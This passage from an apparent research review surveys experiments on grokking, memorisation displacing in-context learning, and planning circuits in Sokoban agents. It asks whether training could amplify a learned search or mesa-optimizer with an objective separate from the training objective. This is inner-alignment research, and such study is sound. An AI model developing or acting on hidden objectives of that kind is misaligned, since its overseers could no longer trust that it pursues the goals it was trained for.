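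In five runs, the finished network relied on only six or eight neurons. Until shortly before the jump in test accuracy, these neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the other neurons slowly decayed. After the jump, the small group alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions, and the remaining neurons got steadily worse at reproducing them. Individual neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out. Merrill and colleagues think the growth in norm probably caused the takeover, but they didn't test this by intervening on the neurons.

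The size of the group suggests what it computes. Eight neurons are enough to detect each combination of three values separately, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a variant with six. A solution with four neurons also exists, but training never found it. This is evidence against any simple claim that training finds the most compact circuit, but it doesn't contradict the efficiency account, because a circuit with fewer neurons doesn't necessarily have a smaller norm.

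### Grokking without weight decay

The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. But other researchers had seen grokking without it, and Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their own explanation.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced much of the problem to rounding. They found that once a network fits every training example, most of the gradient soon goes into scaling up its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision 1 plus anything less than about one eight-millionth rounds to 1. So when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the gradient that would strengthen the correct answer disappears. Training then stops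 before the general circuit has had time to grow.

Two experiments tested this explanation. The first replaced the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows much more slowly, which prevents the rounding error. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose. The second removed the part of each gradient step that only scales the existing weights. Networks then generalised without a long period of overfitting first, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

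These results show that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is necessary for grokking, but efficiency may still matter. The second method takes small steps at right angles to the weights, which hardly change the norm, so it can lower the loss only by getting better logits from roughly the same norm, which is what efficiency means. Prieto and colleagues also cite a proof by Lyu and Li (2020) that in a common class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the correct answer's lead relative to the weight norm even after the network has fitted all its training data. This may be the built-in tendency to favour general circuits that Varma and colleagues suspected, which rounding errors would usually cut short.

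A circuit's efficiency depends on what training penalises. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties that favour either weights with many zeros or weight matrices of low rank. Networks still grokked modular addition, and with the penalty that favours zeros, the ordinary weight norm rose even as they generalised. In a simpler linear problem whose true solution was mostly zeros, weight decay alone did not lead to the general solution, but the penalty that favours zeros did. A general circuit therefore benefits from a penalty only if its weights score low on that penalty. A circuit that performs search might score low on one penalty and high on another.

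Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, dispute the 2023 account more directly. They first trained a network to grok addition modulo 113, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on addition modulo 107. With only 20% of the pairs, the second network generalised even without weight decay, and its weight norm kept rising. Networks trained without the first network's outputs did not generalise within 30,000 steps. Singh and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not explain grokking, and that generalisation is possible below the critical dataset size.

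Their first conclusion agrees with Prieto and colleagues' results, but the second is less certain. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise from 12–16% of the pairs after millions of epochs, so 20% may not be below the critical size. The first network's probabilities also contain information that the correct answers alone do not. A circuit that memorises the answers would no longer fit the training signal as well as the general circuit does, so this competition differs from the one Varma and colleagues analysed.

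The weight norm still has a large effect on how long displacement takes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded a network's weight norm when it grokked in normal training. They then retrained it from the same starting weights while holding the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. In the main range they tested, from 15% below the recorded value to 15% above it, the network always grokked, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the delay. The effect changed when they added layer normalisation, a common component that makes the output less dependent on the size of the weights. The work is a preprint, and they did not manipulate the circuits themselves, but the results suggest that weight decay mainly affects how quickly the general circuit displaces memorisation.

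Other measurements fit this. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay raised to the power 0.64, so doubling weight decay shortens that time by about a third. The time falls even more steeply as the share of the data used for training increases.

### Solutions between memorisation and the formula

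The sharp jump in these experiments may also depend on an unusual feature of the tasks. Varma and colleagues assume, much as Shah did in his reply to Pope, that circuits fall into two clusters, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between.

Even modular addition has at least one intermediate solution. Merrill and colleagues found that before grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen additions was already above chance and matched the share of test pairs it could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer. On modular division, where the order of the numbers matters, accuracy before grokking was near zero. The addition network had therefore combined memorised answers with a simple rule long before it learned the full formula. The long plateaus in the semi-grokking experiment may be further intermediate stages, but nobody has identified the circuits behind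 them.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several learning rules on modular addition. Every rule that led to grokking produced a general circuit with the same kind of trigonometric algorithm, but the number of neurons in the circuit depended on the rule. Changing how training distributes gradient or weight decay among neurons increased the share in use from 60% to 99%, with similar accuracy. A neuron stayed in use if its gradient was large enough relative to forces such as weight decay.

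Memorisation also persists when the general circuit cannot produce every training answer. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies arithmetic networks trained with some deliberately wrong answers. No formula for addition can produce those answers, so a network that fits them has to store them. The networks still grokked, and grokked sooner when fewer of the answers were wrong. Similarly, a second circuit survives in the maze network because the first one fails at hard junctions.

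Attempts to predict the outcome from learning speeds have had mixed success. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates the size at which networks start to grok from the point where memorising and generalising take equal time. When weight decay was varied, that point did not improve on predictions from the modulus and weight decay alone. Only 19 of the 42 combinations could be used, so the test was weak.

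### A search for grokking in a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same delay in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by comparing ten checkpoints from its training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it with questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist subjects.

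Li and colleagues found that different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, so there was no single moment at which the whole model grokked. Performance on related questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material. The model, OLMoE, sends each word through selected specialised subnetworks. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took became more alike, which Li and colleagues interpret as a move from memorisation to shared methods.

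The evidence for displacement is much weaker for OLMoE than for modular addition. OLMoE saw most of its training texts only about once, so a low loss on a text need not mean that the model had stored it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have counted some of this as generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so a sharp rise in accuracy within each group is partly due to the grouping. They tracked routes through the model rather than circuits, and more similar routes could mean either that a general circuit replaced memorised answers or that the model added new circuits beside them.

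### The winning circuit does not search

The trigonometric circuit scores all 113 possible answers, but this is not a search. Any network that chooses from a set list of answers scores all of them, including one that only memorises. The circuit finds the sum's position on the circle before it scores anything, and each score is a fixed combination of the same few numbers. It never generates an option, works out its consequences or uses the result to select what to try next.

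These experiments give some support to the idea that training could amplify a search. The trigonometric circuit has several parts that must work together, and it grew after memorisation had already reduced the training loss to almost nothing. So an early circuit doesn't always prevent a complicated one from growing later. But the general circuit also had a head start. Varma and colleagues note that it typically uses the frequencies that were strongest in the random starting weights. Random weights contain every frequency to some degree, so training only has to strengthen a few. They are much less likely to contain a crude route generator and an evaluator that happen to fit together.

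Ungrokking might carry over more directly, because it doesn't depend on how the general circuit works. If a maze network with a path search continued training on only a handful of mazes, memorised turns could displace the search even though the search still gave the correct turn at every junction. Adding more mazes would favour the search again, as long as its main competitor was memorisation. The exit rule is harder to displace, because it needs no additional norm for each new maze in which it works. None of the modular addition experiments included a competitor of that kind.

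## In-context learning experiments: when memorisation replaces a learned algorithm

The trigonometric circuit that wins in modular addition applies one fixed formula to every input, but other small transformers learn to fit a model to data. Their prompt contains examples of an unknown rule, which they have to infer and apply to a new case. This is called in-context learning. A network that does it by reducing its error on the examples performs optimization within a single forward pass (one run of the input through its layers). Often the same network could also answer from what it memorised in training, which is called in-weights learning. These experiments are therefore the closest controlled test of a learned optimizer against memorisation. In many of them, the general method forms first and memorisation later displaces it, which is the reverse of grokking.

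### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt gives *N* pairs of an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and an answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, all from the same unknown rule *y* = *wx*, followed by a new input *x*. An ordinary program could estimate *w* by gradient descent on half the average squared error over the pairs. If it starts from *w* = 0 and takes one step with learning rate η, its estimate is

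*w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*

and its prediction for the new input is

(η/*N*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>* (*x<sub>i</sub>* · *x*)

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that an attention layer can compute this sum. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each other position, and uses the results as weights in a sum of those positions' values. If the query is the new input, the keys are the earlier inputs, the values are the earlier answers, and the output is scaled by η/*N*, the layer gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally makes the attention weights positive and has them sum to 1.

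The layer also updates the examples. It subtracts from each answer the part that the new estimate already explains, so the next layer starts from the remaining errors and can take another step. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, three layers work as follows:

| After layer | Estimate of *w* | Remaining errors on the examples | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
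| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the distance to it.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input dimensions. The trained layer matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and blending its weights with the construction's left the loss unchanged. Training had also tuned the step's learning rate to suit the problems. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, on linear regression data, the one-layer linear attention network with the lowest loss performs one step of gradient descent. Networks with several layers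 did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

### A weak kind of optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which is a generous use of the term. The update rule and the loss it reduces are both fixed in the weights, so changing the objective would require retraining. The network also takes only as many steps as it has layers. A one-layer network adds up the earlier answers in proportion to how well their inputs match the new one, without comparing candidates. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this is closely related to kernel smoothing, a standard way of averaging nearby data points. Vendrov objected that a broad enough definition of search would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, and the same objection applies here.

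The description fits better when the network has several layers. Each layer uses the remaining errors to improve the previous layer's estimate, which makes this a simple optimizing circuit that refines a candidate. But its criterion is squared error on the examples in the prompt, and minimising that error gives good answers in training. These experiments can therefore show whether training keeps such a circuit, but they provide little evidence about circuits with an objective separate from the training objective.

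Another gap is that the general strategy in the competition experiments is not always gradient descent. In the classification tasks, the strategy is to find a matching example in the prompt and copy its label, though Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that this might be a special case of in-context gradient descent. In the regression tasks, researchers compare the network's outputs with those of a known statistical method but usually don't check how the network computes them.

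### In-context learning fades as the loss falls

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight pictures with their labels, then a ninth picture whose label the network had to give. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

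Two tests measured the two strategies separately. The first gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random for each prompt, so the network could beat 50% only by copying from the prompt. The second left the queried character out of the prompt, so the network had to answer from memory. Accuracy on the first test rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, whereas these runs lasted up to 50 million. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it didn't show that the network was losing its ability to copy from the prompt.

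The variety of the data had a large effect on in-context learning. With more characters, it reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. More pictures of each character also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. When Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 pictures each, in-context learning did better with 12,800 characters and 20 pictures of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 of each. They suggest this is because each character appears less often in the first dataset. By the earlier argument about reach, a memorised label gains only from prompts about its own character, while the matching strategy gains from every prompt.

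Real text contains a few very common words and many rare ones. In-context learning peaked much later and declined slowly when character frequencies followed a moderate version of this pattern. It never appeared when they followed an extreme version, presumably because a few memorised labels covered most of the prompts.

Singh and colleagues also looked for signs that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. In networks with a wider residual stream, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. Less competition is a likelier explanation for this than width directly improving in-context learning, because extra width didn't consistently help networks trained on prompts that only in-context learning could solve. It did help networks that had to rely on memory. Singh and colleagues present this evidence as preliminary.

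Copying from the prompt is enough to get every training example right, so it is unclear why memorisation wins at all. Singh and colleagues conjectured that attention can never match two pictures perfectly, so some of its weight goes to the wrong example and slightly limits the network's confidence. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as confidence in the right answer rises, even long after every answer is correct.

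### The winner reuses parts of the loser

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, largely the same team, returned to the question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a network small enough to analyse part by part. It had two layers with eight attention heads each. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a query, and the full dataset had 12,800 characters.

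The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid of memorisation and copying from the prompt. Suppose that in training character A always has label 24 and character B always has label 25. The network is then given a prompt that pairs A with 25 and B with 24, and has to label A. In-context learning would give 25. Late in training, the network gave 24, so it had memorised which label belongs to A. Yet if 24 appeared nowhere in the prompt, the network almost always failed. Even after a run 16 times as long, it got only 0.08% of such prompts right, compared with about 0.008% by chance. The network recognised the memorised label among those in the prompt and copied it, but could hardly produce it from memory alone. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "constrained recall".

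For in-context learning, first-layer heads attach information about each character to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose character matches the query and copy it. Constrained recall uses the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the character before it, so the second layer picks the label that was paired with the query during training.

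Two experiments support this account:

- They took checkpoints from throughout the run and gave each one the second layer of the finished network. After an initial phase, this hardly changed the behaviour at any checkpoint, so the second layer had stayed much the same while the strategy changed.
- They gave later checkpoints the first layer of an earlier one, without any further training. The behaviour then stayed almost as it had been at the earlier checkpoint, although the rest of the network came from later in the run.

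So one strategy displaced the other mainly through changes in the first layer. The shift was gradual, and both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts.

Sharing parts also helped in-context learning to form. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the second layer of the finished model learned quickly. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they ran a stricter test using second layers from a network that had trained only on constrained recall. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million prompts into training worked. Earlier ones were presumably too undeveloped to help, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

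The product formula for circuit strength predicts this effect when another circuit already maintains some of the parts. The effect also supports the idea that training could build a search from components with other uses. But once constrained recall had fully formed, switching to the ordinary training data never produced in-context learning, although that data normally does.

The team also tested whether in-context learning depended on lucky starting weights. They identified the three first-layer heads it relied on, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads disabled. In-context learning still emerged, slightly later than before and in other heads. At least in this network, it did not require a ready-made circuit in the original three heads.

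### When the faster strategy lasts

Singh and colleagues reduced their findings to a toy model with the loss

(*E*<sub>1</sub> + μ) × *E*<sub>2</sub> + α*C*

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the error of in-context learning and *E*<sub>2</sub> is the error of constrained recall. Each strategy is a product of three parts, and the two strategies share two of them. The part that only recall uses contains 160 numbers, while the part that only in-context learning uses contains 20, so the recall part is slower to learn. *C* is large when both unshared parts are strong, so it represents their competition for the first layer. Because the errors are multiplied together, perfecting recall removes the first term, whereas perfecting in-context learning leaves μ × *E*<sub>2</sub>.

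With μ = 0.1, in-context learning formed quickly and then faded as recall caught up. With μ = 0, in-context learning became dominant and remained so, because recall could not improve the fit any further. The model predicts that in-context learning will last if it forms faster than recall and fits the training data equally well.

To test this, the researchers made the matching picture in the prompt identical to the query, instead of another picture of the same character. This removed the imperfect match that they had blamed in 2023. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like those in the earlier study, but it normally fades so slowly in the larger network that this run is weaker evidence about the very long term.

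A strategy can therefore lose out because it fits the training data slightly less well, even if it gets every training answer right. In the maze network, memorised turns might replace a path search that occasionally misread a wall. This could happen late in training, on mazes that both had learned to solve much earlier.

The effect of in-context learning on the output faded, but the strategy that replaced it still used half of the in-context learning circuit. A new first layer could quickly learn to perform in-context learning with that half, so a short period of training on suitable data might well bring the old strategy back.

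### From a general to a specialised solution in regression

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to the one von Oswald and colleagues used. Each prompt contains up to 16 noisy examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients. In training, the rule always comes from a fixed set of *M* rules, so a larger *M* means more diverse data.

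The general strategy is ridge regression, which finds the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the examples plus a penalty on large coefficients. The specialised strategy stores all *M* rules and averages them, giving more weight to rules that fit the examples better. It gives the best possible predictions for the *M* training rules but does badly on new ones.

A case with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training rules have slopes of 1 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.125, as in the experiment. If the only example is (1, 1.8), the specialised strategy puts 92% of the weight on slope 2 and estimates 1.92, while ridge regression estimates 1.6. If the example is (1, −1), ridge regression estimates −0.89, while the specialised strategy puts nearly all of its weight on slope 1, the nearer of its two stored rules, so its estimate has the wrong sign.

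"Memorisation" is a slightly misleading name for the specialised strategy, which scores a list of candidates against a criterion and favours the best. This looks more like a search than ridge regression does, although the strategy cannot generate a candidate that was absent from training. A result in which it prevails over ridge regression therefore shows a loss of generality, but not necessarily a loss of optimization.

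Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, without weight decay, at many levels of diversity.

| Number of training rules | Course of training | Strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Straight to the specialised strategy | Specialised |
| 6–8 | Slight detour towards ridge regression | Specialised |
| 16–128 | Approaches ridge regression, then turns away | Specialised |
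| 182–256 | Approaches ridge regression, then turns partly away | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Straight to ridge regression | Ridge regression |

The networks trained on 182 and 256 rules were still improving very slowly when training stopped, so their mixtures may not have been stable.

They explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity, measured by the learning coefficient λ. With few rules, the specialised solution is both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so the network learns it from the start. With more rules, the specialised solution becomes the more complex of the two, so the network learns ridge regression first and later moves to the more accurate solution. With many rules, specialising adds a lot of complexity and little accuracy. Their estimates of λ partly support this explanation. The value for specialised networks rose with the number of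 rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where networks began to learn ridge regression first. But it levelled off above 32 rules, where the explanation requires it to keep rising.

The theory also predicts that the specialised solution should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite number of rules, because its loss is always slightly lower. In the experiment, networks trained on 362 or more rules never moved away from ridge regression, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why. The networks may have been too small to store so many rules accurately, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. They may have needed longer training, although those just above the threshold came closest to ridge regression around step 30,000, with most of training still to go. Changes late in training may also have made the networks harder to alter, or gradient descent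 may not follow the Bayesian account.

### Four algorithms in one network

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a longer series of strategies. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence had 512 symbols and came from one of *N* fixed chains, with *N* between 4 and 2,048.

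A network can predict the next symbol by retrieval, working out which training chains the sequence resembles, or by inference, using only frequencies in the sequence. Either method can use counts of single symbols or of pairs of neighbouring symbols, which gives four algorithms. A weighted average of the four reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly, so Park and colleagues could track each algorithm's weight during training.

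Retrieval dominated when there were few chains, and inference from pairs dominated when there were many chains and enough training. With intermediate numbers of chains, the network began with retrieval, switched to inference, and then slowly went back to retrieval. With 64 chains, the return began after about 1,000 steps. Park and colleagues estimated each strategy's share using only sequences from the training chains, but the shares also predicted how the network's performance on new chains improved and then declined.

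After the network returned to retrieval, Park and colleagues could reconstruct the transition probabilities of training chains from individual neurons, which they couldn't do while inference from pairs dominated. This suggests that inference had not merely outweighed memorised chains that were already present in the same form, but the researchers call their evidence about mechanisms preliminary.

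The more easily the network could memorise each chain, the more chains were needed for inference to win. A chain with two possible symbols instead of ten has few probabilities to store, and retrieval won even with 2,048 of these chains. Making the network four times as wide multiplied the number of chains needed by 16. Park and colleagues think that retrieval forms relatively faster in a wider network and so leaves less for inference to improve. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives some support to an explanation based on speed, because slowing one circuit's learning changed the point at which that circuit won.

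Singh and colleagues found the opposite effect of width in 2023, when wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. Greater width may both make memorisation easier and reduce the competition for space, and which effect is larger could depend on the task.

### Predicting when the switch happens

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain such results with one formula. They used regression, classification and a simpler version of the Markov task, in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each, they compared the network with an ideal memorising predictor, which considers only the tasks in the training set, and an ideal generalising predictor, which considers every task that could have been in it.

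Wurgaft and colleagues' model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on each predictor's fit to the data and its complexity, and fit counts for more relative to complexity as training proceeds. With only three adjustable numbers, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including at levels of diversity and training length that they had not used to set those numbers.

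The model also predicts that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of training tasks, and the experiments confirmed this. The free energy formula helps explain why. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra complexity of memorising them and halves the gain in accuracy, the switch requires a little over four times as much data.

In the regression experiment of Carroll and colleagues, networks trained on 16 rules began to turn away from ridge regression at step 2,570, and those trained on 128 rules did so at step 14,700. With eight times as many rules, the switch began less than six times as late. This seems to be a discrepancy, but these steps mark only the start of the switch, not its completion. The learning rate was also still rising throughout this period, so later steps were larger and the step counts understate the difference.

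Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the networks' weights, so their "share" of a predictor describes behaviour and could rise without any circuit having grown. A formula that predicts outputs doesn't show that two separate circuits produce them. The 2025 character network also moved smoothly between two strategies, even though those strategies shared a whole layer.

### Does weight decay preserve in-context learning?

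Varma and colleagues suggested that weight decay preserves in-context learning because the circuits behind it are efficient. A circuit that copies labels from the prompt works for any number of characters without increasing its parameter norm.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues in 2023 support this. As they increased L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, in-context learning declined more slowly. With enough regularisation, it did not decline during the runs, and memorisation of labels faded instead. They concluded that in-context learning needs a lower weight norm than memorisation does. When they increased the penalty further, in-context learning faded again but memorisation did not replace it, probably because the penalty was too strong for either strategy.

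Set beside the later results, weight decay is only one of several things that can preserve in-context learning.

| Experiment | Weight decay | Fate of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, 12 layers (2023) | None | Faded |
| Characters, 12 layers (2023) | Moderate | Lasted as long as the runs |
| Characters, 2 layers, matching picture differs from query (2025) | Not varied | Faded |
| Characters, 2 layers, matching picture identical to query (2025) | Not varied | Lasted |
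| Regression, 16–128 rules | None | Faded |
| Regression, 362 or more rules | None | Lasted |

In the regression experiment, ridge regression persisted without weight decay once there were enough rules. In the two-layer character network, removing a small disadvantage in fit was enough for the learned algorithm to persist. Park and colleagues mainly vary the data, the network's design and the length of training, so their main comparisons don't test the hypothesis.

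The penalty's effect also depends on which weights it applies to. In 2023, Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to one type of layer at a time. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted better when they penalised the layers that process the pictures or the fully connected layers, where earlier work suggests that networks store facts. This fits the efficiency account, because memorisation may need most of its norm in those layers. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a penalty weakens whichever strategy depends on the penalised weights. Carroll and colleagues describe the opposite effect in the model from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, where a penalty aimed at the in-context circuit can cause memorisation to replace it.

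The hybrid strategy also complicates the comparison of efficiency, because in the two-layer network both strategies use the same second layer. That layer's norm counts towards both, so any difference in efficiency has to come from the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues didn't measure that difference. None of these studies measured how much norm each strategy needs to produce a given logit, the test of efficiency that Varma and colleagues used in modular addition.

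The regression task would allow a clearer test. In ungrokking, the strength of weight decay hardly affected the critical dataset size, because both circuits fitted the training data equally well. Here the specialised strategy fits better, so the strength should matter. Suppose that specialising lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds 100 to the squared parameter norm. The total loss is then lower for the specialised strategy if α is below 0.0002, and lower for ridge regression if α is above it. If the hypothesis is right, repeating the experiment with stronger weight decay should let ridge regression persist with fewer than the 362 rules it needed without weight decay.

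## Game-playing networks: planning and heuristics in one agent

The in-context learners refined an estimate over a few layers, but they never had to choose a sequence of actions. Some game-playing networks do, and they are the closest known cases of a searching circuit operating alongside heuristics. Researchers have found that networks trained on the puzzle Sokoban, and one that plays chess, represent moves well ahead of the current one, although nobody built a search procedure into them. Most of this work examines finished networks, so we learn more from it about how search and heuristics combine to determine a move than about how training set the influence of each.

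### A Sokoban agent that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 randomly generated levels using model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or model of the game. Their DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent has a memory laid out like the grid and runs its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels.

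An agent that plans should do better when it has more time to compute. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents received no new information during these steps, so any gain had to come from the extra computation. The DRC agents' success rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%. Agents with a simpler recurrent network, whose memory had no grid layout, did not improve.

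Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels by training a smaller agent, whose memory they wiped at every step, and keeping only levels that it failed ten times in a row. This removes most levels that a network can solve by reacting to the current picture, so the test measures planning on levels where heuristics are weakest.

The size of the network also affected how well it generalised. With only 10,000 training levels, the main agent's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller agent with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. In the Markov chain experiments, by contrast, wider networks memorised more readily. The main agent also did about three times as much computation per move as the smaller one, which may have made a general method easier to learn. The scores don't show which circuits either agent used.

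### Reading the plan and changing it

Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so later researchers looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and applied linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate over five forced thinking steps.

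A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent used what their probe found, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activity so that the probe would read the long route. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on standard hard levels, trying to change the direction of individual pushes.

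| Edit to the plan | How often the agent followed it | With random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way round (Bush and colleagues) | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| Push a box the long way round (Bush and colleagues) | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |
| Push a box in a chosen new direction (Taufeeque and colleagues) | 49% | Not reported |

The last figure is low partly because many of the chosen pushes would have trapped the box, and such edits tended to fail. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own planned steps had much less effect, averaging 7%. The box routes seem to determine most of the plan, and the agent's walking route follows from them.

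Bush and colleagues also made 200 levels in which an obvious move conflicts with a good plan. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The fully trained agent solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority after enough thinking steps. Writing the missing step into its plan could also make it succeed without the extra time.

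The agent had the same weights in both conditions. It made the greedy move or followed the longer plan depending on how much of the plan was complete when it had to act. A searching circuit's share of the output can therefore change within a single level, and measuring it only at the first move would underestimate it. The same pattern appears in standard levels, some of which Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved only with extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

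### How one network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning mechanism in the DRC agent from the 2024 study. Its memory has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid. They identified 59 as path channels. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box or the agent will move right from that square at some later point. The network builds a route in five stages:

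1. Filters that read the picture raise the path channels near boxes and targets, which creates the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Filters that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.
3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a route from running through them.
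4. If a route reaches a dead end, the extension filters carry the negative values back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another route grow, which is a form of backtracking.
5. Where pieces of route conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. A further set of channels then reads the next move from the square where the agent stands.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the channels had carried over from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. The comparison doesn't measure the relative shares of search and heuristics, because the network can recompute a simple rule from the current picture even after losing its memory. Multiplying the weights of the extension filters by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10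 grids. They found similar channels and filters in four other networks they trained separately.

This circuit optimizes in the broad sense, since it generates partial routes, discards those that meet obstacles and keeps the strongest. The 2024 study used a narrower definition of search, under which a network has to form several plans, predict their outcomes and select the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues found no values attached to individual plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. The thinking time a level required also had little relation to the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine.

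The circuit also contains a heuristic, a preference for straight routes, that determines which candidates the network develops first. Search and heuristics therefore do not contribute separately to this agent's output.

### Planning over the course of training

Bush and colleagues saved their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to detect the agent's plan representations and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only with extra thinking time. Probe performance and the number of these levels rose together, mostly early in training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plan representations were fairly well developed.

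This correlation may only reflect general improvement, which could raise both measures. The probes predict what the agent will do at that stage of training, and a skilled agent probably behaves more consistently than a beginner, making it easier to predict. Comparing the plan at the beginning and end of the thinking steps within a single checkpoint gives better evidence. The ability to improve a plan during these steps also appeared early, and the checkpoints that had it were the ones that solved more levels with extra time.

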